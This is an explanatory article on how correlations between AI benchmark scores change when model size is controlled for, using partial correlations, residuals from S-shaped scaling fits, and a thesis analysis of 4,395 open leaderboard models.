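# Controlling for model size when measuring correlations between AI benchmarks

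## Why benchmark scores rise and fall together

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, typically publish scores on a dozen or more benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, even though the tests look very different.

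AI models differ enormously in size, and bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores might rise and fall together even if the benchmarks don't all draw on one shared ability. Size may be a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either affecting the other. For example, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but most of that correlation goes away among children of the same age. Researchers who tested whether the same is true of benchmark scores among models of the same size got different answers.

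### Size, scale and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The parameter count, or model size, is the number of parameters in the network. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has about 1.56 billion, and the later Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion. Because counts range from millions to hundreds of billions, researchers usually take the logarithm, so that going from 1 to 10 billion parameters counts for as much as going from 10 to 100 billion.

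Scale is a broader term than size, covering a model's parameters, training data and training computation. These mostly grow together, though a developer can train a small model on an unusually large amount of text.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) recounts the original finding that when developers increase parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, the model's error at predicting text falls smoothly, following a power law. This means each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same fraction. If the first removes 15% of the error, the next removes 15% of what is left.

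That law concerns the prediction of text. Benchmark scores also generally improve with scale, but much less regularly, and describing how closely they follow scale requires a measure of correlation.

### Measuring what tests share

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It divides the covariance of the two by the product of their standard deviations:

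r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight-line fit to the other explains. A correlation of 0.5 means that the line explains 25% of the variance. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 90 on one test and 30, 35 and 40 on another. Both tests put the models in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.92 because the points do not lie on a line.

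In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders marked the answers of 17 models. Parameter count correlated with the average mark at 0.56 (Pearson) and 0.68 (Spearman), but three of the models' sizes were estimates because their developers keep them secret. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was statistically significant, though such a small sample could easily have missed a real effect.

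When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman described it in human test scores in 1904. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to be good at spatial puzzles. The average correlation between cognitive tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis tries to explain such a pattern with a small number of unobserved variables. In the simplest version there is one, the general factor g, and each test score is

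x_i = λ_i g + e_i

where λ_i is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on g) and e_i is whatever is peculiar to that test, including measurement error. If the scores are standardised and the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Nothing in this algebra identifies g. It could be an ability, or it could be parameter count under another name.

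Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, but it does not separate what the tests share from the noise in each. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to a large collection of recent benchmarks. The first component captures about half of the variance and has positive weights on its main benchmarks, from science questions to programming. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. It has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software on its own and negative weights on vision and mathematics, and the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

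### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a standardised suite of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but one factor was not enough to describe the data. Their analysis supported three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (plain next-word prediction) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

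All three factors rose with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, also correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50).

These numbers deserve some caution because 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index (CFI), a common measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian version of the analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks, so the grouping is probably not an accident of the method.

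A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many entries were slight variations on one another, which can inflate correlations, so the researchers removed near-duplicates until 591 models remained. Two looser selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

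All the correlations among Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The data fit a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests and one specific factor for what the knowledge and reading tests shared beyond the general factor. The data did not fit the structure Ilić and Gignac had expected, which had four separate abilities and was modelled on a standard theory of human intelligence. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

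Scores on different tests correlate much more strongly in AI models than in people, partly because AI benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions. Chance therefore affects their scores less than it affects scores on a human test of modest length, and less noise means higher correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the mean correlation dropped to 0.63. Their set of tests was also narrow, with nine of the 12 drawn from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. The three composites of general knowledge, all from MMLU, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, about what one would expect from three parts of the same exam.

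Burnell and colleagues found three factors behind benchmark scores in 2023, while a 2024 study found one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the two results as an example of how such findings depend on the choice of tests and models. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a more general factor could still underlie them.

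### Newer models, same pattern

The models in those two studies are long out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, maintains a matrix of correlations between benchmarks that includes models up to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. The median Spearman correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, although the description of the method and the group's short summary, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, both give the number of benchmarks as 15. Epoch AI uses ranks because scores bunch up as models approach the top of a test, which makes the relationship between benchmarks nonlinear.

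When the benchmarks are sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One would expect a much wider gap if each benchmark mainly measured the skill in its name.

Figures from other recent data sets are as high or higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, in which one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a mean correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete scores on five core benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

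Benchmark scores rise and fall together partly because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years is almost guaranteed to show high correlations, regardless of what the tests have in common. Epoch AI cites METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL to Opus 4.5, and it correlates strongly with other benchmarks that cover a similarly long period. If a benchmark only has results for models released since December 2024, its ranking of those models can more easily differ from the rankings on other benchmarks.

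Krakauer tried to get around this by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer reads the drop as a sign of growing specialisation, which it may be, but four models are too few to be strong evidence. With only four, the scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

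### How closely the general factor follows size

If the general factor only reflected parameter count, the two should correlate almost perfectly. Ilić and Gignac tested this, and later authors have cited their result both as a correlation of about 0.6 and as 25% of the variance. These figures don't agree, because a correlation of 0.6 would mean 36% of the variance. Kearns attributes the 25% to a LOESS curve, a flexible line that follows the local trend in a scatter plot.

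In the original paper, Ilić and Gignac had sizes for 579 models and dropped two outliers, of 180 and 238 billion parameters. For the remaining 577, the general factor correlated with parameter count at 0.54 (Pearson, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59) and 0.62 (Spearman, 0.60 to 0.67). The "about 0.6" is therefore the rank correlation. A straight line explains 0.54², or 29% of the variance. A fitted curve (a cubic spline) explained a further 6.3 percentage points, for a total of about 35%, which matches the total implied by the test statistic they report for the curve.

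The 25% figure appears only in a passing remark in the paper's discussion, where it is not tied to any curve. The paper includes a LOESS line for models below 80 billion parameters but reports no share of variance for it. Since 25% is lower than even the straight line's 29%, it is best treated as a loose approximation or a slip. The same arithmetic gives about 24% for the specific factor, knowledge and reading, so the remark may come from confusing the two factors, though that is a guess. The figure to use is a correlation of 0.54 to 0.62, or roughly a third of the variance.

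General-factor scores climbed steeply with model size up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 billion on. Ilić and Gignac used the plain parameter count. Taking its logarithm would straighten some of the curve but leave the Spearman correlation unchanged, because the order of the models would stay the same.

So about two thirds of the variation in the general factor has no connection with parameter count in this sample. Size may still matter more than this suggests. Half of the models had 7.24 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect of size is harder to detect in a sample with few large models. Parameter count is also only one part of scale. Training on more text can raise scores on every benchmark without adding parameters, and Ilić and Gignac lacked data on how much text most of the models had learned from. *AI Cartography*,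 by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), covered over 4,000 models and again found a general factor that correlates strongly with parameter count.

### What would be left without size?

The figures from Burnell and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much model size could contribute to the correlation between two abilities. If both abilities depend on log size and nothing else connects them, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with log size. For comprehension and reasoning, that product is 0.70 × 0.51, or about 0.36.

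| Pair of factors | Correlation found by Burnell and colleagues | Correlation expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, size alone would produce most of the connection between the three abilities. But with only 29 models, the uncertainty is large. The first correlation, 0.51, has a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.73, and 0.36 is well within that range. The data are consistent with size explaining everything the abilities share, or rather little of it.

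Larger samples can do better, and in the one Kearns analysed, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for model size. Researchers disagree about how to control for size and how to interpret the correlation that remains. The underlying question is whether, among models of equal size, those that are better at one task still tend to be better at others.

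## How the effect of size is estimated and subtracted

Researchers usually keep models of all sizes, estimate how much size contributes to each score, and subtract it. The most direct way to compare models of equal size is to correlate scores only among models of one size, such as 7 billion parameters, but this discards most of the data.

### The partial correlation

Take two benchmarks, X and Y, and let Z be the logarithm of model size. The partial correlation subtracts the correlation that size alone would produce, r_XZ × r_YZ, from the observed correlation and rescales what remains:

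r_XY·Z = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Suppose all three variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of X from Z is r_XZ × Z, and the residual, the part of X that the line doesn't predict, is X − r_XZ × Z. The residual of Y has the same form. The covariance of the two residuals is r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ, and their variances are 1 − r_XZ² and 1 − r_YZ². Dividing the covariance by the product of the residuals' standard deviations gives the formula.

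For example, suppose that two benchmarks each correlate with log size at 0.7 and with each other at 0.64. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.49, which leaves a covariance of 0.15 between the residuals. The residuals have only 51% of the original scores' variance, so the partial correlation is 0.15/0.51, or 0.29. Simply subtracting 0.49 from 0.64 would give about half that value.

When both benchmarks have the same correlation with log size, R, the formula shortens to

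(r − R²) / (1 − R²)

where r is the observed correlation and R² is the share of variance that size explains in each benchmark. This reaches zero only when R² equals r. To account for the whole of a correlation of 0.64, size must therefore explain 64% of the variance in both benchmarks, which means correlating with each at 0.8. Smaller effects of size remove surprisingly little:

| Variance that size explains in each benchmark | What is left of a correlation of 0.64 |
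|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 64% | 0.00 |

If size explains 31% of the variance in each benchmark, the formula gives roughly the drop that Kearns found, from 0.64 to 0.48.

Benchmarks differ a lot in how closely their scores follow model size. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that log size explained 81% of the variance in how well they recalled facts but only about 50% of the variance in their linguistic competence. These figures correspond to correlations with log size of 0.90 and 0.71. Multiplying them gives 0.64, the correlation that two such tests could show through size alone, even if they shared no ability. If two tests barely followed size, almost all of a 0.64 correlation between them would come from something else.

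The formula also gives rough partial correlations between the three factors of Burnell and colleagues: 0.25 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.14 between comprehension and language modelling, and −0.04 between language modelling and reasoning.

### From the formula to residuals

One can get the same number without the formula, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark and correlating what the lines miss. This takes longer, but it allows the analyst to replace the line with a curve. The procedure has four steps:

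1. Take the logarithm of each model's parameter count.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that predicts the score from log size. This is the scaling fit.
3. Subtract the predicted score from each model's actual score to get its residual.
4. Correlate the residuals of every pair of benchmarks. The results are the residual correlations.

A model with a residual of +9 on a test scored nine percentage points higher than is typical for its size. A positive residual correlation means that models that score higher than expected for their size on one test tend to do so on the other. This correlation is less reliable if the first two steps are done badly, because a poor measure of scale or a curve of the wrong shape leaves part of the effect of scale in the residuals.

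The procedure works for other confounders too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* to study models during fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task, in this case judging whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on a test that resembled the training data and on seven tests that did not. A model that is getting better at the task will probably improve on all of them, so they predicted each of the seven scores from the score on the first test and correlated the residuals. These correlations showed no general pattern. They were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another.

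Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh showed in 1933 that removing a straight-line trend from every variable and then regressing the residuals gives the same slope as including the trend in a single regression. Removing the trend from only the explanatory variable also gives that slope, but a partial correlation requires removing it from both variables. In the worked example, subtracting the effect of size from only one of the two benchmarks would give a correlation of 0.15/√0.51, or 0.21, instead of 0.29.

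Residuals carry slightly less information than the scores they come from, because fitting the line uses up some of the data. Ronald Fisher showed in 1924 that, for each variable controlled for, a partial correlation is as uncertain as an ordinary correlation from a sample with one observation fewer. This loss is trivial for thousands of models and small even for the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, but 29 is a very small sample to begin with. The 95% interval around their partial correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.14 to 0.57, even ignoring the uncertainty in the factors themselves. Fitting a flexible curve instead of a line loses more information, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point would leave no residuals to correlate.

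### Why the fit should be S-shaped

A straight line has no upper or lower limit, but a benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Owen (2024) compared ways of predicting benchmark scores from the amount of computation used in training. According to Kearns, the most accurate was a logistic curve, the S-shaped function

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

with u rising in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Kearns uses the same kind of curve with parameter count in place of computation.

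There is a simple argument for why scores should follow an S-shape, which Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out in detail. Suppose that answering a question takes T tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the model must get every one of them right. If L is the model's avoidable error at predicting text, its chance of getting a single token right is roughly exp(−L), and its chance of getting all of them right is exp(−L × T). Scaling laws say that L falls as a power of training computation, C, so

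accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

where A and α are constants. Plotted against log C, accuracy stays near zero, climbs, and levels off just below 100%. This is a Gompertz curve, which is lopsided: it is steepest at an accuracy of 37%, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The argument treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, so it explains the general shape better than the details.

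Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, arrived at the same formula from data. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the curve to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with an extra bend. However, which curve was more accurate depended on the benchmark, with each ahead on six of the 12.

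All of those models came from one team using similar methods. Models on a public leaderboard come from hundreds of developers and scatter much more widely around any curve, so a logistic curve would be hard to distinguish from a Gompertz curve, though either should be easier to distinguish from a straight line.

### Allowing for guesses

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options should score about 25%, but a plain logistic curve predicts a score near zero for a small enough model. As Kearns describes it, Owen dealt with this by subtracting the expected score for guessing and letting the fitted curve shift up or down. But the curve's height is fixed at 100 points, so if its bottom is at 25%, its top is at 125%.

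Kearns prefers a formula from item response theory, the branch of psychology that models how people answer individual test questions:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b)))

Here n is the parameter count, c is the score expected from guessing, b is the log size at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula originally gave the probability that a person of a certain ability answers one question correctly. Kearns replaces ability with log size and applies the formula to a whole test, assuming for simplicity that all its questions are equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve shallower, but a lower fitted value of a can account for much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar curve to put many benchmarks on one scale, and treats the slope as a measure of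 how widely a test's tasks vary in difficulty.

Suppose a test has four options per question, a equals 1, logarithms are natural, and a model with 10 billion parameters is halfway up the curve. The predicted score at 10 billion parameters is then 25 + 75/2, or 62.5%. At 1 billion, the exponential term equals 10, so the predicted score is 25 + 75/11, or 31.8%. At 100 billion, it is 93.2%. The predicted score for a model with 7 billion parameters is 55.9%, so a model of that size that scores 65% has a residual of about +9 percentage points.

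The true floor isn't always one divided by the number of answer options. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. The curve in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of forecasting larger models' scores from smaller models, stays completely flat at the floor until a certain scale, then rises.

The ceiling of the curve can also be wrong, because many benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions that keep even an excellent model below 100%. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixed the floor at 25% for HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, but estimated the ceiling from the data. If an analyst assumes a ceiling of 100% on two tests where the real limit is 95%, the largest models will tend to fall below the curve on both. Their residuals will then be negative on both tests, which will make the tests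 seem to share something beyond size even though the correlation comes only from ignoring the flawed questions.

### What a straight line leaves behind

Suppose that five models score exactly what the curve in the example above predicts, so that size determines everything. An analyst who fits a straight line to their scores gets these results:

| Parameters | Score | Straight-line prediction | Residual |
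|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 25.7% | 20.8% | +4.9 |
| 1 billion | 31.8% | 41.7% | −9.8 |
| 10 billion | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0 |
| 100 billion | 93.2% | 83.3% | +9.8 |
| 1,000 billion | 99.3% | 104.2% | −4.9 |

The line explains 95% of the variance, which is excellent by the usual standard, but the residuals come entirely from size. A second benchmark with the same curve would have the same residuals, so the residual correlation between the two would be 1, even though they have only their dependence on size in common.

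Plotting the residuals against size, or testing whether a curve in log size can predict them, can reveal the mistake. Correlating the residuals with log size would not catch it, because a least-squares line always leaves residuals that have zero correlation with the variable it was fitted to.

The spurious correlation can also be negative. If the second benchmark is harder, and models reach its halfway point at 100 billion parameters instead of 10 billion, the spurious correlation falls from 1 to 0.07. If they reach it only at 1,000 billion, it falls to −0.39. Fitting a straight line therefore makes benchmarks of similar difficulty look more closely related than they are, and can make benchmarks of very different difficulty look negatively correlated. A reader might mistake this pattern for evidence of two separate abilities, one for easy tests and one for hard ones.

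Real models vary for many reasons besides size, which weakens these artefacts, so they would rarely be this extreme. A larger sample wouldn't remove them, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong line more precise.

### Scores near chance or near the ceiling

Even if the curve has the right shape, the residuals of models at either end of it are not very informative. On a four-option test with 250 questions, models that guess will average 25%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points by chance. If many models in a sample are guessing on two tests, their residuals on one test are unrelated to their residuals on the other, which pulls the residual correlation towards zero. At the other end, a model that gets 99% of answers right has almost no room for a positive residual, however capable it is. The residual correlation therefore mostly reflects models in the middle of the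 curve.

For this reason, Krajewski and colleagues excluded training runs that scored within five points of chance when they fitted their main curve, noting that the scores of such runs vary more and disturb the fit. This makes sense for forecasting but is riskier in a study of residuals, because the small models that score above the cutoff include those that were lucky or unusually good for their size, while the ordinary ones are excluded. The fitted curve is then too high at the small end.

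Measurement error matters more after the subtraction than before it. Suppose that measurement error makes up 10% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, that size explains 50%, and that the benchmarks correlate at 0.64. The residual correlation is (0.64 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.28. Subtracting the effect of size removes none of the measurement error, which now makes up 20% of the remaining variance. Without that error, the residual correlation would be 0.14/0.40, or 0.35. A fall in the correlation after controlling for size can therefore overstate how much of the link between two abilities is due to size.

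Some researchers straighten the S-curve instead of fitting it. They transform each score with the inverse of the logistic function, which turns an S-shaped relationship with log size into a straight line, and then use ordinary linear methods. Bu and colleagues use the quantity

ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

and Kearns uses a rescaled version of it to prepare data for factor analysis, though not for the residual correlation of 0.48. The transform is undefined at a perfect score, where it requires dividing by zero, and at or below chance, where it requires the logarithm of zero or of a negative number.

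On the four-option test with 250 questions, a model with 64 correct answers gets a transformed score of −4.8, and one with 63 gets −5.9. A model with 62 is below 25% and has no transformed score. About half of all models that guess will score below 25%. Near the middle of the scale, one extra correct answer changes the transformed score by only about 0.02. The method therefore gives the most weight to differences among models that are barely better than guessing, where the scores are least informative.

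Analysts can drop the undefined scores, but this again selects for lucky models. They can instead replace those scores with a value just above chance, but the choice of value can affect the result. Kearns gives no rule for such scores. Fitting the S-curve to the raw scores and subtracting the fitted values, as Kearns did for the residual correlations, avoids the problem.

### Ranks before or after the subtraction

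Ranks can make the result depend less on the exact shape of the curve, but the two ways of using them have different effects. For the residual correlations, Kearns fits a logistic curve to the raw scores, subtracts it, and then computes a Spearman correlation, which ranks the residuals. This keeps a few extreme residuals from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct a badly shaped curve. In the example with the five models, the two benchmarks have identical residuals and therefore identical ranks, so the Spearman correlation would still be 1.

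The alternative is to convert the variables to ranks before the regression. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of how easily researchers can steer a model's behaviour from inside, does this and then computes the partial correlation from the residuals. For benchmarks, this means ranking the models by size and by each score, fitting a straight line that predicts each score's ranks from the size ranks, and correlating the residuals. The result is the same as putting Spearman correlations into the partial correlation formula. The five models have the same order on size and on both benchmarks, so the lines fit perfectly and the residuals are all zero, as they should be.

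Ranking first therefore works for any steady rise with size, whether or not it is S-shaped. However, ranks don't show how far apart the sizes are. If 200 models have between 7.0 and 7.3 billion parameters and ten have between 13 and 70 billion, the first group spans 20 times as many ranks as the second, although its models barely differ in size. The straight line through the ranks can then miss part of the effect of size.

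### When the form of the control matters

The form of the control for model size mattered to the results of *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026). Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write differently make fewer of the same mistakes. For each of the 703 pairs among 38 models, they used text compression to measure how differently the two models write, and they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

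Both measures depend on how capable the models are, so Tieman and Markou controlled in three ways for each pair's average accuracy and the accuracy gap between its two members. The linear version used the raw values of the average and the gap, the quadratic version added their squares and product, and the third version used their ranks instead. All three versions used ranks for the two main variables.

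| Form of the control | Partial correlation | 95% interval | Benchmarks with a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.03 | 8 of 10 |
| Quadratic | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 | 9 of 10 |

With the linear control, the association is about half as strong, and its interval includes zero. A researcher who used only that control might have concluded that models' writing differently has no clear effect on the mistakes they share.

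Tieman and Markou traced the discrepancy to curvature. After the linear adjustment, the squares and the product of the two capability measures still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared mistakes and some of the variation in writing style. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the parts they explained were positively correlated, which pushed the estimate up towards zero. In a study of benchmark scores, the residual correlations are mostly positive, so an upward push would make them look stronger than they are.

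The choice of control variables had an effect of similar size. With the rank method, the correlation was −0.05 when controlling for the gap alone and −0.27 without any control for capability. Capability is not the same as model size, and these correlations are across pairs of models instead of single models, so the numbers don't carry over to benchmark residuals.

Boglioni and colleagues repeated their analysis with straight lines and with flexible curves and found only minor differences. One likely reason is that they predicted one accuracy from another. Accuracies have a floor and a ceiling, and if two of them approach these limits at a similar pace, the relationship between them can be fairly straight. Model size has no ceiling, so accuracy plotted against it will eventually level off.

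## What was left after size was removed from 4,395 open models

In a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns applied the residual method to 4,395 language models and 19 tests. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Three quarters of the correlation remained, a figure that understates how much size mattered.

### The models and the tests

The scores come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so its size is public. Hugging Face tested every submission with the same software and kept all results public, so developers could not hide bad ones. When the leaderboard closed, it covered 4,576 models, from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists several kinds of entry: newly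 pretrained models, chat models, models fine-tuned on specialist data, and merges, which combine existing models without further training.

Kearns analysed BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks and a collection of very different tests. Its creators picked 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater, out of 204 contributed by researchers around the world. Kearns excluded four that lacked results for some models and kept the other 19 subtasks, most of which have 250 questions. Kearns also dropped 181 models with incomplete results, after finding no sign that they differed from the rest in size, release date or overall performance.

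These six subtasks give an idea of the range:

| Subtask | What the model has to do | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | Answer questions about a short table of penguins' ages, heights and weights | 5 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | Answer questions about the colours of objects in a list | 18 |
| Ruin names | Pick the small spelling change that makes a film or band name funny | 6 |
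| Sports understanding | Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 2 |
| Web of lies | Work out whether the last person in a chain of accusations tells the truth | 2 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow a series of swaps and name who ends up with what | 3, 5 or 7 |

Each question came with three solved examples. The software counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model didn't have to write one out. Every model therefore answered every question, and one that was guessing would get about 50% on the eight subtasks that have two options.

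### How closely the scores followed size

Kearns fitted a separate logistic curve to each subtask. Size explained the most variance in Ruin names (52%) and the least in Web of lies (12%), which correspond to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.35. The curves also differed in steepness and in how large a model had to be before its score began to rise.

Scores on the logic puzzle Web of lies depend little on model size, possibly because many of the models were guessing. A person would solve the puzzle by working through the accusations one at a time, but models on the leaderboard couldn't write out these steps. When models guess, their scores differ by luck, which is unrelated to size.

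The floors of two curves look too low. The leaderboard split two subtasks, Tracking shuffled objects and Logical deduction, into versions with three, five and seven options, and Kearns merged them back together. Guessing should get about 22.5% on the merged subtasks, but Kearns lists both as having seven options, which puts the floor at 14.3%. If the fits used that value, as the formula implies, small models that were guessing would tend to score above the curve on both subtasks, which would make the two seem more closely related than they are. This mainly affects one pair of subtasks out of 171, so it can hardly have changed the average.

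### Which pairs stayed close

Before the subtraction, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest was between Penguins in a table and Reasoning about colored objects, which both involve looking up properties in a list. The lowest, between Sports understanding and Web of lies, was still statistically significant, but with this many models, any correlation above about 0.03 would be.

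After the subtraction, some pairs had slightly negative correlations. The partial correlation formula gives only a rough illustration of what happened to the pairs at the two extremes, because it treats the fit of a curve and a correlation between ranks as if both came from one straight-line analysis.

The two list-reading subtasks, on penguins and coloured objects, should still be strongly correlated among models of the same size. Size explained at most 52% of the variance in any subtask. Even if it explained that much of both, their correlation would fall only from 0.93 to (0.93 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.85.

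Sports understanding and Web of lies probably had no positive correlation left after size was removed. Size explained 12% of the variance in Web of lies, the lowest figure for any subtask, so it explained at least 12% in Sports understanding. Size alone should therefore produce a correlation of at least 0.12 between them, slightly more than the 0.11 that Kearns found. If size explained 30% of the variance in Sports understanding, the residual correlation would be about −0.10.

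The correlation of −0.10 is weak, but guessing cannot explain why it is negative, because guessing only pulls correlations towards zero. There might be a real trade-off, if training a model heavily on logic puzzles leaves it knowing less about basketball. A poorly fitting curve could also produce a negative correlation.

Some pairs have negative correlations, so the residuals no longer strictly form a positive manifold. Kearns still describes them as a moderately positive manifold, which is a fair summary because the average correlation is 0.48 and could hardly be that high unless most pairs were well above zero. Cognitive tests in people have about the same average correlation, although those tests are noisier.

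### Does the average make sense?

The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is about what one would expect given how well size predicted the scores. Suppose, again for illustration, that size explains 30% of the variance in each subtask, which is near the middle of the range Kearns found. The partial correlation formula then turns 0.64 into 0.49. This nearly matches the observed 0.48, so the remaining correlation is unlikely to be an artifact of the logistic curves.

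To account for the whole correlation, size would have to explain 64% of the variance in scores, and it did not explain that much in any subtask. If size had predicted all 19 subtasks as well as it predicted Ruin names, a correlation of 0.25 would have remained. These results apply only to parameter count, and a better measure of scale might explain more.

Chance has little effect on correlations in a sample this large. If the models were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.48 would extend only about 0.02 in each direction. Many are versions of the same base models, so the true uncertainty is larger.

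### A quarter of the correlation, nearly half of the covariance

The correlation fell by a quarter, but size can account for more than a quarter of what the subtasks share. In the illustration, each subtask has a variance of 1, so the covariance between two subtasks equals their correlation, 0.64. Size contributes 0.30 of this, so removing it lowers the covariance by 47%, to 0.34.

The correlation falls less than the covariance because subtracting the effect of size also reduces the variance of each subtask, from 1 to 0.70, and the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

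Suppose that scores on two tests each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that is 10 points above average on one test will typically be 6.4 points above average on the other. Among models of the same size, scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and one score also predicts the other somewhat less well. A model that is 8.4 points above average for its size on one test will typically be about 4 points above average on the other.

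Someone choosing between two models with 7 billion parameters can use the residual correlation to predict whether the one that is better at logic will also be better at detecting sarcasm. With a correlation of 0.48, that prediction is moderately good. The covariance is more useful for understanding why scores on this leaderboard rise and fall together, and nearly half of it is associated with size.

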